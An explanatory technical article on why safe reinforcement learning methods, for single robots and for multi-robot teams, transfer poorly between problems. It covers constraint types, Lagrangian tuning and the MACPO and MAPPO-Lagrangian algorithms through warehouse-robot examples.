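# Why safe reinforcement learning methods transfer poorly between problems, with one agent and with many

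## Safe reinforcement learning and what it means for it to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses an action from what it observes. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must earn reward while keeping down a second number, the cost, which designers assign to unsafe events. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in a shared environment, and in safe MARL they must also satisfy safety constraints. Researchers develop most of these methods in simulators, and people who have surveyed the field doubt that the methods transfer well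 from their original problems to others.

Suppose a team of three robots fetches goods from shelves and brings them to a packing station through narrow aisles. The team earns a reward of 1 for each delivery, and a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends touching a shelf or another robot. Robots trained on the reward alone would take shortcuts that risk collisions, because a bump lowers the reward only if it delays a delivery. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator for similar tasks, the Multi-Robot Warehouse, in which users can vary the size of the map and the number of robots.

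Designers write the cost by hand. In a simulated task on the code page for *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, a robot incurs a cost of 1 if it comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. The 1.8-metre threshold is specific to that robot and its walls. In a warehouse aisle less than 3.6 metres wide, a robot under the same rule would always be within 1.8 metres of one side, so it would incur the cost constantly.

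### One robot, then three

With a single robot in the hall, the standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$, one or more costs $c(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. With one cost, the robot needs a policy $\pi$ that solves

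$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The number $d$ is the cost limit. Later events are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per time step. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the weights sum to 100, so a limit of 0.1 allows contact in roughly one time step in a thousand. The limit applies only to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it without violating the constraint. Stricter requirements, such as a zero-violation constraint under which the robot may never touch anything, call for different algorithms.

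The best policy for a CMDP may have to choose at random, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. Suppose that at the start of each run the robot can take a short aisle with an expected cost of 0.3 or a detour with no cost. Under a limit of 0.1, the policy that makes the most deliveries takes the short aisle with probability 1/3, which brings its expected cost to exactly 0.1. A constrained policy can be fragile because training for reward uses up all the cost that the limit allows. If worn brakes raise the cost of the short aisle from 0.3 to 0.45, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.15, which is 50% above the limit, while the number of deliveries may hardly change.

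For the whole team the model becomes a constrained Markov game. In the version that Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, set out, all robots act at once, and the next state depends on their joint action $\boldsymbol{a}=(a^1,a^2,a^3)$. They share one reward $R(s,\boldsymbol{a})$. Each robot $i$ has its own costs $C^i_j$ and limits $c^i_j$, and the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ must maximise the shared reward while satisfying

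$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C^i_j(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le c^i_j\quad\text{for every robot } i \text{ and every cost } j .$$

The cost function takes only the robot's own action, but the expected cost depends on the policies of all three robots, because another robot's move changes the next state, which can change the cost there. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead defines each cost as depending directly on the joint action. Under either definition, no robot can guarantee that its cost will stay within its limit. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other, when either could have crossed safely alone.

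This coupling also limits how much theory carries over from one agent to several. Some single-agent algorithms have proofs of how fast they learn and how well they satisfy the constraint. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two reasons why those results do not apply to constrained games. The joint optimisation problem is non-convex, so a series of local improvements may not end at the best solution. Each agent also faces a non-stationary environment. While the first robot learns when an aisle tends to be clear, the other two are learning as well and start to use that aisle at other times.

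The formal definition gives every policy the full state, but a real robot observes only its surroundings. The usual solution is centralised training with decentralised execution, which Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the dominant paradigm in cooperative MARL. During training, the algorithm has access to all agents' information, often through a central critic, a network that estimates future reward from all agents' observations and actions. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each robot acts on its own observations. According to Hu and colleagues, such methods typically assume a fixed set of agents and full observability during training, and they often struggle when the team or its observations change at deployment. For example, a critic whose input is the combined observations of three robots has no input for a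 fourth robot's observations.

Methods for keeping the team safe fall into three families. One is constrained optimisation, which builds the cost limit into training. It does this either by solving a constrained problem at each update or with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight that turns the constraint into a penalty on the reward. Gu and colleagues introduced a multi-agent algorithm for each approach, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian respectively.

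Shields and control barrier functions restrict the policy's actions. A shield checks each proposed action and blocks or changes those it classifies as unsafe. A control barrier function is a function of the state. Its sign marks a safe set, and its change over time shows whether an action keeps the system inside that set.

Reward penalties multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the reward, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that the weight needs tuning and that the penalty does not guarantee that the policy will satisfy the constraint.

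Some of these methods come with guarantees that do not fully carry over to practice. Gu and colleagues prove that under an idealised version of MACPO, every new joint policy earns at least as much reward as the last and stays within every cost limit. The proof requires small policy updates and quantities that a practical program can only estimate. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) lists the gaps between theory and practice (sampling error, local approximations and a finite search for the step size) and concludes that practical updates of neural policies do not guarantee that every trajectory satisfies the constraints. So even on the original task, the evidence that the practical algorithm is safe comes largely from tests, and those results apply only to the tasks tested.

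### What moves to the new problem, and what changes there

Suppose the company opens a second warehouse. Its engineers could reuse the algorithm by training new policies from scratch in the new hall, using MAPPO-Lagrangian with the same hyperparameters (settings chosen by the designer rather than learned in training, such as the learning rate). They could instead reuse the policy by copying the trained networks onto the new robots and running them. Or they could reuse only a safety component, such as the shield from the first hall, and put it around whatever policy the new robots have.

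An algorithm, a policy or a shield may transfer even when the others do not. Hu and colleagues distinguish the first two as learning adaptability and policy adaptability. An algorithm may train well on many problems but produce, each time, a policy that works on only one of them. A policy may also transfer well even though its training depended on restrictive assumptions. Their scheme has no separate category for shields. Safe learning needs one, because engineers can often design a shield without any training, from a safety rule and a model of the robots, and the shield can then fail in the second hall for reasons unrelated to the policy inside it.

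For policies, it also matters how much adaptation an experimenter allows. Hu and colleagues propose a scale whose strictest level is zero-shot reuse, with fixed networks and no data from the new problem. Next comes conditioning, where the policy receives information about the new task or its partners while it runs, but the network's weights don't change. Fine-tuning allows further training in the new environment. Full retraining is the boundary case, and they do not accept it as evidence that the original policy was adaptable. In a warehouse, these distinctions also matter for safety, because a robot that fine-tunes in the second hall learns partly by colliding with things there, unless the extra training takes place in a simulator.

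The second hall can differ from the first in several ways. The constraint may change while everything physical stays the same, for example if the new site's insurer allows only a tenth as many contacts or demands half a metre of clearance around people. The old policy then breaks the rules even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The dynamics may also change, for example if a polished floor lengthens the braking distance, so that a gap that used to be wide enough is now too small.

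The number of agents may grow. Three robots form three pairs that can collide, and six robots form fifteen, so the number of possible collisions grows faster than the team. An agent's partners may also change while their number stays the same. If one of the three robots comes from another manufacturer and passes oncoming traffic on the left, while the other two learned to pass on the right, it will meet them head-on even though each robot follows a sensible rule.

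The task may change too. For example, robots that used to deliver to the packing station may now restock shelves, which takes them into parts of the hall they hardly visited in training. The largest change is to a different field, such as from warehouse robots to an electricity grid. A policy that outputs wheel speeds can't control a grid, so only the algorithm, or at most the general method for building a shield, can transfer between fields.

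Hu and colleagues group most of these changes into shifts in task and dynamics, in population and role, and in partners and conventions. In their questions about trained policies, they do not mention a changed constraint, the one change specific to safe learning. A real second warehouse would probably bring several changes at once, and a bad result there would not show which of them caused it. This is a good reason for evaluators to state, as Hu and colleagues ask, what they are testing, which assumption they have shifted, when the shift occurs and what adaptation they permit.

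### The claim in the surveys

The claim that safe methods built for particular problems transfer poorly to others appears in several places, in stronger and weaker forms. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* states it most directly. It says that existing approaches to multi-agent safety suit small numbers of agents and may not apply to large systems, and that most research assumes the environment doesn't change. It also says there is less research on generalisation for several agents than for one.

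Hu and colleagues write that safe MARL methods assume agents operate synchronously, and therefore fail when update rates vary or messages arrive late. They also observe that researchers often evaluate MARL methods, including constrained ones, under fixed conditions that match each method's assumptions, which makes it hard to tell how general the methods are.

In the paper that introduced MACPO, a safe multi-agent method, Gu and colleagues wrote that most earlier methods of this kind came from robotics and either relied on supervised learning or needed specific assumptions about the state space and the dynamics. They added that, without a shared benchmark, the ability of those methods to generalise "is unclear". A year later, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues noted, without criticising this, that several safety benchmarks have cost and reward functions tailored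 to specific tasks.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes specific limits of individual methods. One multi-agent shielding method needs a formal safety specification and "problem-specific knowledge in advance". Among single-agent methods, a controller for lane changes on motorways may suit only two-lane roads, since it considers a single lane-change option at any time, and a method that predicts the next few steps may not work well over long horizons. Mirchevska, the lane-change controller's lead developer, and co-workers later combined learning with formal verification and obtained a method that performed well on motorways with any number of lanes. The two-lane limit therefore came from the first controller's design rather than from the lane-change problem, and removing it took a redesign.

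None of these passages reports a measured loss from transfer. Most are hedged with "may" or "unclear", and they support only the claim that few people had tried the methods on other problems, which is weaker than showing that the methods fail there. The statements are also not fully independent, since Shangding Gu is first author of both the MACPO paper and the review, and the remark in the MACPO paper is part of an argument for a new algorithm. Kushwaha and colleagues still describe safe MARL as a young research area in 2026, so the lack of tests is not surprising. The surveys give good reason to suspect that the methods transfer poorly, but experiments are needed to measure how large the problem is.

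Those experiments need a baseline, because reinforcement learning transfers poorly even without safety requirements. Ahmed and colleagues say that a key obstacle to its wider use is its limited ability to generalise to even small variations from the training conditions. With several agents, they add, the size of the team may vary, and each agent must also generalise to the others with which it cooperates or competes. They also point out that nobody can expect generalisation if training and test tasks may differ arbitrarily. A safe policy that fails in the second warehouse therefore proves little by itself, because an ordinary delivery policy might have failed there too.

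Poor transfer could still matter more for safety than for reward. A team that makes five per cent fewer deliveries is slightly worse, whereas a team that exceeds its cost limit by five per cent has failed the requirement. Unsafe events are also rare, so a short trial can miss the failure. Suppose the polished floor triples the rate of contact, from one time step in a thousand to three. If contacts occur independently, a trial of 500 steps in the new hall has a more than one in five chance of showing none. With several robots, one that brakes too late also raises the costs of the robots around it, including those whose own policies still work.

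To separate these effects, engineers would train one team with the cost limit and one without it, move both to the polished floor, and record how deliveries and contacts change for each. They would then repeat the experiment with a single robot in the hall, trained once with the limit and once without it. The difference between the two teams' changes would measure how much the constraint adds to the ordinary difficulty of transfer. Subtracting the same difference for the single robot would measure how much the other robots add.

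## Different definitions of safety call for different algorithms

Before engineers can compare contacts in two warehouses, they have to decide which patterns of contact count as unsafe. They could limit the average number of contacts, limit the share of runs with any contact, or forbid contact altogether. These are different mathematical problems, which researchers solve with different algorithms. A method that works in one warehouse can therefore fail in another just because the second warehouse defines safety differently.

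### Four kinds of limit

Call one run of fixed length an episode, and let $C=\sum_{t=0}^{T}c(s_t,a_t)$ be its total cost, without discounting. The main requirements in the literature are

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{expected cost:} && \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le d\\
&\text{chance constraint:} && \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } t)\le \delta\\
&\text{conditional value at risk:} && \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\le b\\
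&\text{zero violation:} && \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(c(s_t,a_t)=0)=1\ \text{for every } t
\end{aligned}$$

The standard CMDP limits expected cost. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines it as the expected cost in the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction, so $\alpha=0.95$ refers to the worst 5%. Kushwaha and colleagues instead use $\alpha$ for the worst fraction itself, so a value of $\alpha$ copied from one paper to the other may refer to a different share of episodes.

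Suppose 100 episodes accurately represent how a policy behaves. Under policy A, the robot is in collision for ten time steps in one episode and has no collisions in the other 99. Under policy B, the robot is in collision for one time step in each of ten episodes and has no collisions in the other 90.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 0.1 | 0.1, met | 0.1, met |
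| Collision in at most 5% of episodes | 1%, met | 10%, not met |
| Collision in at most 0.5% of episodes | 1%, not met | 10%, not met |
| Mean cost of the worst five episodes at most 1.5 | 2, not met | 1, met |
| No collision at all | not met | not met |

The two policies have the same mean cost, but only A meets the 5% limit and only B meets the CVaR limit. A is preferable if every collision, however short, stops the hall for an inspection, while B is preferable if a long collision wrecks the robot and a short one only scratches it. *SteinGate* (2026) criticises expected-cost limits because a policy can offset rare catastrophic failures with a large number of safe runs.

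An algorithm that limits only expected cost does not distinguish between policies A and B. A proof that it keeps the mean at 0.1 only weakly constrains the other requirements. An episode with a collision costs at least 1, so at most 10% of episodes can contain one. The total cost of 100 episodes is at most 10, so the worst five can't average more than 2. Policy B reaches the 10% bound and policy A reaches the bound of 2, so the proof can't establish anything tighter, and it can't establish zero violation.

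Even a proof that holds "with high probability" may limit only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm selects during learning meets the expected-cost limit. That probability accounts for chance in the learning process, not for variation in a policy's cost from one run to the next.

Zero violation is mathematically an expected-cost limit with $d=0$, since nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are all zero. It is a harder problem in practice because Lagrange multipliers tend to become unstable at a zero limit, and test episodes alone can't confirm that a policy meets the limit, since they can miss rare collisions. A convincing argument for zero violation therefore needs a model of the system or other knowledge of its structure, such as a control barrier function.

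### What it costs to convert one limit into another

An engineer with a good algorithm for one kind of constraint might try to rewrite a new requirement in that form. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows when this is possible for seven common formulations, not including CVaR. It distinguishes exact transformations, where the rewritten constraint allows the same policies as the original, from conservative approximations, where the rewritten constraint also rules out some policies that satisfied the original.

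The simplest conversion assigns a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe state, which turns a limit on the expected time in such states into an ordinary expected-cost limit.

A limit on a total can also become a limit on each step, if the program keeps track of the remaining budget. The budget $\eta_t$ starts at the full limit and changes by

$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

A limit on a total can be converted into a limit on each step, because the total stays within the limit exactly when no step uses more than what is left. Suppose a robot must never make more than ten contact steps in a shift. After seven, it can make three more, but it can take this into account only if it observes the count so far. Adding the count makes the state larger, and a policy trained without it has to be retrained.

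Wachi and colleagues point out that this conversion requires costs that are never negative. A battery breaks this assumption because recharging counts as a negative cost. A robot could finish its shift within its total energy budget even though its battery ran flat halfway through. A limit that the running total must respect at every moment is called an anytime constraint, and it needs separate treatment.

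Wachi and colleagues convert a limit on total expected cost into a limit for each step, set to the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. Fixed step limits can't replace these. Suppose an episode has two steps and a total limit of 0.1. One policy incurs an expected cost of 0.1 at the first step and nothing at the second, and another does the reverse. Both are acceptable, so the limit for each step must be at least 0.1. But then a policy that incurs 0.1 at both steps also meets the step limits, even though its total is 0.2. An algorithm that takes its step limits as fixed inputs therefore can't solve the original problem without further changes.

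For chance constraints, Wachi and colleagues offer only a conservative approximation, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps. This is sufficient because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than that number. However, an algorithm that used this approximation would reject Policy A, even though it meets the real requirement. Policy A collides in 1% of episodes, well within a 5% limit, but its expected number of collision steps is 0.1, twice the converted limit of 0.05.

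The loss disappears if the first collision ends the episode, because the count then can't exceed one. The conversion therefore suits a drone whose flight ends in a crash better than a warehouse robot that bumps into a shelf and drives on. Discounting causes the opposite error. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so a discounted limit of 0.05 would allow almost 14% of episodes to end in a crash at that step.

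CVaR has a conversion of its own, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced for investment portfolios:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For policy A with $\alpha=0.95$, the minimum is $0.1/0.05=2$, at $\nu=0$, as in the table. For a fixed $\nu$, the formula contains only an expected value, the expected excess of the whole episode's cost over $\nu$. That excess is not a sum of per-step costs, so the algorithm needs the running total cost as part of the state. It must also search for $\nu$. Kushwaha and colleagues note that risk measures such as CVaR typically break the linear structure that classic CMDP methods require.

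The kind of limit also affects how well a finished policy withstands a change in its environment. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers limits on the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold, and warns that small errors in the model can move probability across that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and 20% of a policy's episodes cost 9.9. If a slightly slower brake raises every cost by 2%, the mean rises by only 2%, but all of those episodes now exceed the threshold. If the policy had met both a 5% chance constraint and an expected-cost limit before the change, it would now exceed the threshold in at least 20% of episodes but be at most 2% over the expected-cost limit.

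### Limits for a team

With several robots, the designer also has to decide whether the cost limit applies to each robot or to the team. Four robots might have a limit of 0.1 each, or a limit of 0.4 together. If each robot keeps to 0.1, the team keeps to 0.4, but the team can also keep to 0.4 when one robot incurs all of it and the others none. This is acceptable if the cost is energy from a common supply, but not if it is contact with people and each robot works beside a different person.

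MACPO sets a separate limit for each robot, but it could enforce a team limit if the designer divided the total among the robots in advance. A fixed division may reduce deliveries, however, because a robot in a narrow aisle can use more of the allowance than one in an open area. Using an algorithm that controls only the total to enforce individual limits is worse, because it cannot guarantee any single robot a limit below 0.4.

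*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies two competing players, one trying to raise the reward and the other trying to lower it, under a joint limit on the sum of their expected totals. The paper mentions separate limits as an alternative. A joint limit does not specify which player to penalize when the sum is too high, and the algorithm penalizes both.

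It guarantees that the accumulated excess over $T$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. The measure adds up the excesses before it discards negative values, so an episode below the limit can cancel one above it. The result is therefore of little use to a regulator who cares about each episode.

Other constraints can't be divided among the agents. For example, when two robots must keep a minimum distance apart, whether one robot's move is safe depends on the other's. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) handles such constraints for cooperating agents and requires the constraints to hold in every state. Li and Azizan object that MACPO and similar methods don't ensure this.

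Their method begins with the observation that a state can be free of collisions and still be hopeless. A robot at full speed ten centimetres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no action will stop it in time. The agents therefore learn one set of policies purely for safety, and from these a function $V_h(x)$ that is non-negative wherever those policies can keep the system $x$ safe indefinitely. If $f$ gives the next state and $u_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, agent $i$ may choose from

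$$U_i(x,u_{-i})=\{u_i : V_h(f(x,(u_i,u_{-i})))\ge 0\}.$$

The agents then learn a second set of policies to earn reward within these limits. They update one after another because searching all joint actions at once would take too much computation. Four robots with five actions each have 625 joint actions to compare in a given state, but only 20 individual ones.

The result is a generalised Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. In the generalised version, the policies each agent can switch to depend on what the others do, because all of them must respect the shared constraint. The concept applies to both cooperating and competing agents. In the constrained Nash equilibrium from the paper on the two competing players, likewise, a player who deviates alone either breaks the limit or gains nothing.

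Such an equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for the team. Suppose two cooperating robots share a cost limit of 0.2, and each 0.1 of cost allows the first robot one extra delivery and the second robot two. If the first robot uses the whole allowance, the team gains two deliveries instead of the four it would gain if the second robot used it. This is still an equilibrium because the second robot can't incur any cost without breaking the limit, and the first would only lose deliveries by holding back. Li and Azizan acknowledge that their sequential search for safe policies may miss the best joint solution.

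The proof covers deterministic dynamics and assumes the program can compute each agent's safe actions exactly. It can't do this when actions are continuous, so the practical algorithm, MADAC, replaces the exact sets of safe actions with learned networks and a Lagrange multiplier for each agent, and the proof does not extend to this version.

### What different fields require

Cars must keep a minimum distance at every moment, and even one collision is unacceptable. Voltage in a power grid must stay between a lower and an upper bound at all times, since a single excursion can damage equipment. In wireless networks, the requirement depends on the service. *Task-Oriented Communication Design in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, 2021) explains that broadband needs high bandwidth and tolerates delay, whereas smart manufacturing needs moderate data rates and extremely reliable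 connections with little delay.

A limit on average delay may be enough for broadband, but a factory would more plausibly need a chance constraint or CVaR, because a few late messages can halt a machine even when the average delay is low. The choice of risk measure therefore determines where an algorithm's guarantee is useful. Someone who moves a method from broadband to factory control can reuse the code, but a proof about average delay doesn't adequately limit the risk of late messages.

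The choice of algorithm depends more on the safety requirement than on the field, and one field may have several requirements. For power grids, Kushwaha and colleagues list hard voltage limits, caps on the probability of a blackout and CVaR limits on instability. An algorithm designed for voltage control could therefore transfer easily to a robot arm, whose torque limits also apply at every step, and still be wrong for managing blackout risk on the same grid.

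Researchers have studied these requirements unevenly. Of the 46 entries in Wachi and colleagues' table of representative work, 22 address expected cumulative cost and only four address chance constraints. Two of those four show how much structure such methods need, since one assumes known, linear dynamics and the other uses the conservative conversion to expected counts. Researchers claim safety both during and after training for seven of the eight entries with fixed limits at every step, but for few of the expected-cost methods. Public software libraries mostly implement methods for cumulative costs, so a user with another requirement has less to start from.

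### Whether one general formulation can cover the rest

One general formulation of safety can include others as special cases, so the choice between them may not matter much. *SteinGate*, for example, limits the expected value of a function $h$ of the total cost, and the user picks $h$ to suit the requirement. If $h(C)=C$, the limit applies to the mean cost. If $h$ is 1 for any positive cost and 0 otherwise, it applies to the probability of a collision. An engineer could then change $h$ and keep the rest of the algorithm.

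Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test a similar idea on single robots. Their constraint is $\mathbb{E}[g(s,a)]\le 0$, where $g$ can be any bounded function of a whole trajectory, so it covers cumulative costs, chance constraints and percentile limits. They prove that, with high probability, the violation throughout training stays within a margin that shrinks as the algorithm collects more episodes and its estimates become less biased. They trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

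The exact chance constraint failed this test. It gives each episode a single label, safe or unsafe, and the researchers report that it "tends to stall learning", possibly because the signal is so sparse. Early in training a humanoid may fall in every episode, so every attempt gets the same label and nothing shows which ones came closer to success. For the experiments, they instead used a cumulative cost that assigns nearly 1 to each unsafe state and varies slightly with the distance to the boundary in safe states. The humanoid kept to its height limits while squatting and crawling, and the drone avoided moving obstacles. These results are good, but they were obtained with the familiar cumulative constraint rather than the general chance constraint.

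Mestres and colleagues also calculate how much the substitution weakens the guarantee. Meeting the cumulative limit guarantees a failure probability of at most $\delta\kappa$, where $\delta$ is the intended limit and $\kappa$ depends on the discount factor and the length of the episode. The humanoid's episodes last ten seconds with 50 decisions per second, or 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, $\kappa$ would be about 1.3, so an intended limit of 1% becomes a guarantee of 1.3%. With 0.99, a common default, $\kappa$ would be about 30, and the guarantee weakens to 30%. The designer can restore the 1% guarantee by tightening the constraint by the same factor, but this may reduce the reward considerably.

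The general theorem also requires a lot of data when failures are rare. To estimate a failure probability to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, its bound requires roughly 350,000 episodes per policy update. Bounds like this are usually pessimistic, and the team reports that its experiments used fewer episodes than the bound requires and that the robots were safer than the theory guaranteed. The evidence for the robots' safety therefore comes from those experiments, which tested only requirements to stay within a safe region.

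Research on computational complexity shows limits on how general an efficient method can be. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proved that even approximately optimal policies are NP-hard to compute under anytime constraints (no known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in general), so it allows policies to exceed the budget slightly. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) then gave a single efficient algorithm for policies that don't choose actions at random. It gets as close to the best reward as the user likes, and it can handle a limit on expected cost, a limit that every trajectory must respect, or an anytime constraint.

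The scheme cannot handle chance constraints, or more than one constraint at a time. McMahan attributes this to the problems themselves, which earlier work had shown to be "provably inapproximable". Such proofs rule out an efficient method that works for every problem and every kind of limit, but they concern the hardest cases, and a particular warehouse may be much easier. The restriction to one constraint matters most for teams, because four robots with one limit each have four constraints between them, even if a single controller moves them all.

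## Penalty weights and Lagrange multipliers tuned to one problem

An algorithm that raises reward while limiting cost must weigh one against the other, such as an extra delivery against an extra collision. The designer can either fix a penalty weight before training or use a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts the weight during training, but must still choose the multiplier's starting value and how fast it changes. The right settings depend on the task's rewards and costs, and in experiments with teams of robots, settings that worked on one task often failed on another.

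### The price of a contact

Return to the robot that can take a short aisle with an expected cost of 0.3 per run or a detour with no cost, under a limit of 0.1. Suppose the short aisle allows three more deliveries per run, and the robot takes it with probability $p$. Compared with always taking the detour, a fixed penalty weight $\beta$ gives this policy a score of

$$3p-\beta\cdot 0.3p=(3-0.3\beta)\,p .$$

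If $\beta$ is below 10, the highest-scoring policy always takes the short aisle and incurs three times the permitted cost. If $\beta$ is above 10, the highest-scoring policy never takes it and makes one fewer delivery per run than the cost limit would allow. At 10, every value of $p$ scores the same, so no fixed weight makes the policy that takes the short aisle a third of the time score higher than all others.

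Now suppose the detour in the second warehouse is longer, so that the short aisle is worth six extra deliveries. The robot then switches routes at a weight of 20. In the first warehouse, a robot trained with a weight of 15 never risked a contact. With the same weight in the second warehouse, it always takes the short aisle, although the aisle is no more dangerous and the limit hasn't changed.

The Lagrangian method searches for the weight instead. If $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit, it looks for a solution to

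$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two steps. In the policy step, the algorithm holds the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed and improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, just as it would with a fixed penalty. In the multiplier step, it measures the policy's cost and updates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\}.$$

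The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta=1$, the robot at first always takes the short aisle and exceeds the limit by 0.2, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 per update. After 50 updates $\lambda$ reaches 10, and from then on training favours the detour.

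At the solution, the multiplier equals the reward gained per unit of extra cost budget. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 lets the robot take the short aisle with probability 0.367 instead of 0.333, which yields 0.1 more deliveries, or 10 per unit of cost. In the second hall the same calculation gives 20, and the multiplier would rise to that value without manual tuning, so in principle a Lagrangian method should transfer better than a fixed penalty.

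The learning rate spoils this. If the company awards ten points per delivery instead of one, the right multiplier in the first hall rises from 10 to 100, because the same penalty now has a tenth of the weight relative to the reward. At the old learning rate, the multiplier takes 500 updates to reach 100, and if training stops earlier, the policy is still unsafe.

Changing the units of cost has an even larger effect. If the cost counts tenths of a time step, the short aisle has a cost of 3, the limit is 1 and the right multiplier is 1. At the old learning rate, the first update adds 2 to the multiplier, which overshoots. To reproduce the original 50 updates, the engineer must divide the rate by 100, because the excess is ten times larger and the right multiplier is ten times smaller. In general, multiplying rewards by $k$ requires multiplying the learning rate by $k$, and multiplying costs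 by $k$ requires dividing it by $k^2$.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

The two algorithms that Gu and colleagues published in 2021 update the agents one at a time in random order, and each agent takes into account the new policies of the agents updated before it. For example, if two robots share a doorway and the first has just learned to wait, the second can learn to go through. If both had updated at once, each against the other's old policy, both might have learned to wait.

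This scheme relies on an identity about advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average behaviour from the same state. For two agents, the joint advantage splits into

$$A(s,a^1,a^2)=A^1(s,a^1)+A^2(s,a^1,a^2),$$

so if each agent in turn finds a change with a positive advantage given the changes already made, the joint advantage is positive too.

MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for each agent and each cost. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and trains on the result with PPO, a standard method that discourages any update from changing an action's probability by more than about 20%. It makes five gradient steps per update and adjusts the multipliers after each step. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that, early in training, five steps can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly.

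MACPO has no multiplier learning rate. Its single-agent predecessor, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), solves for new multipliers at every iteration, as *SafeDiSTL* points out, and MACPO does the same. Each agent maximises an estimate of the reward subject to an estimate of its cost and a cap on how far its policy may move. The guarantee comes from a bound on the cost after the whole team has updated:

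$$J^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol\pi})\le J^i_j(\boldsymbol\pi)+L^i_j(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i_j\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i_j=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^i_j|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\bar{\boldsymbol\pi}$ is the new joint policy, and $L^i_j$ uses the states that the old policies visited to estimate how much agent $i$'s policy change alters its cost. The last term allows for errors in that estimate. $D^{\max}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in any state, where KL divergence measures how much a policy's action probabilities have changed. If every agent changes its policy little enough to keep the right-hand side under the limit, the new joint policy is safe. The sum runs over the whole team, so each robot in a team of six is allowed, on average, half as much divergence as each robot in a team of three.

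The permitted policy changes are tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. If an agent is 0.1 below its limit and its own change leaves the estimated cost the same, the policies of the whole team may together change by only $0.1/39{,}600$, or about $2.5\times10^{-6}$. Gu and colleagues' practical version caps each agent's change at 0.0065 on their simulated walking robots, about 2,600 times as much, and applies the cap to the average change over states instead of the maximum. It also replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations around the current policy. When the result breaks the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

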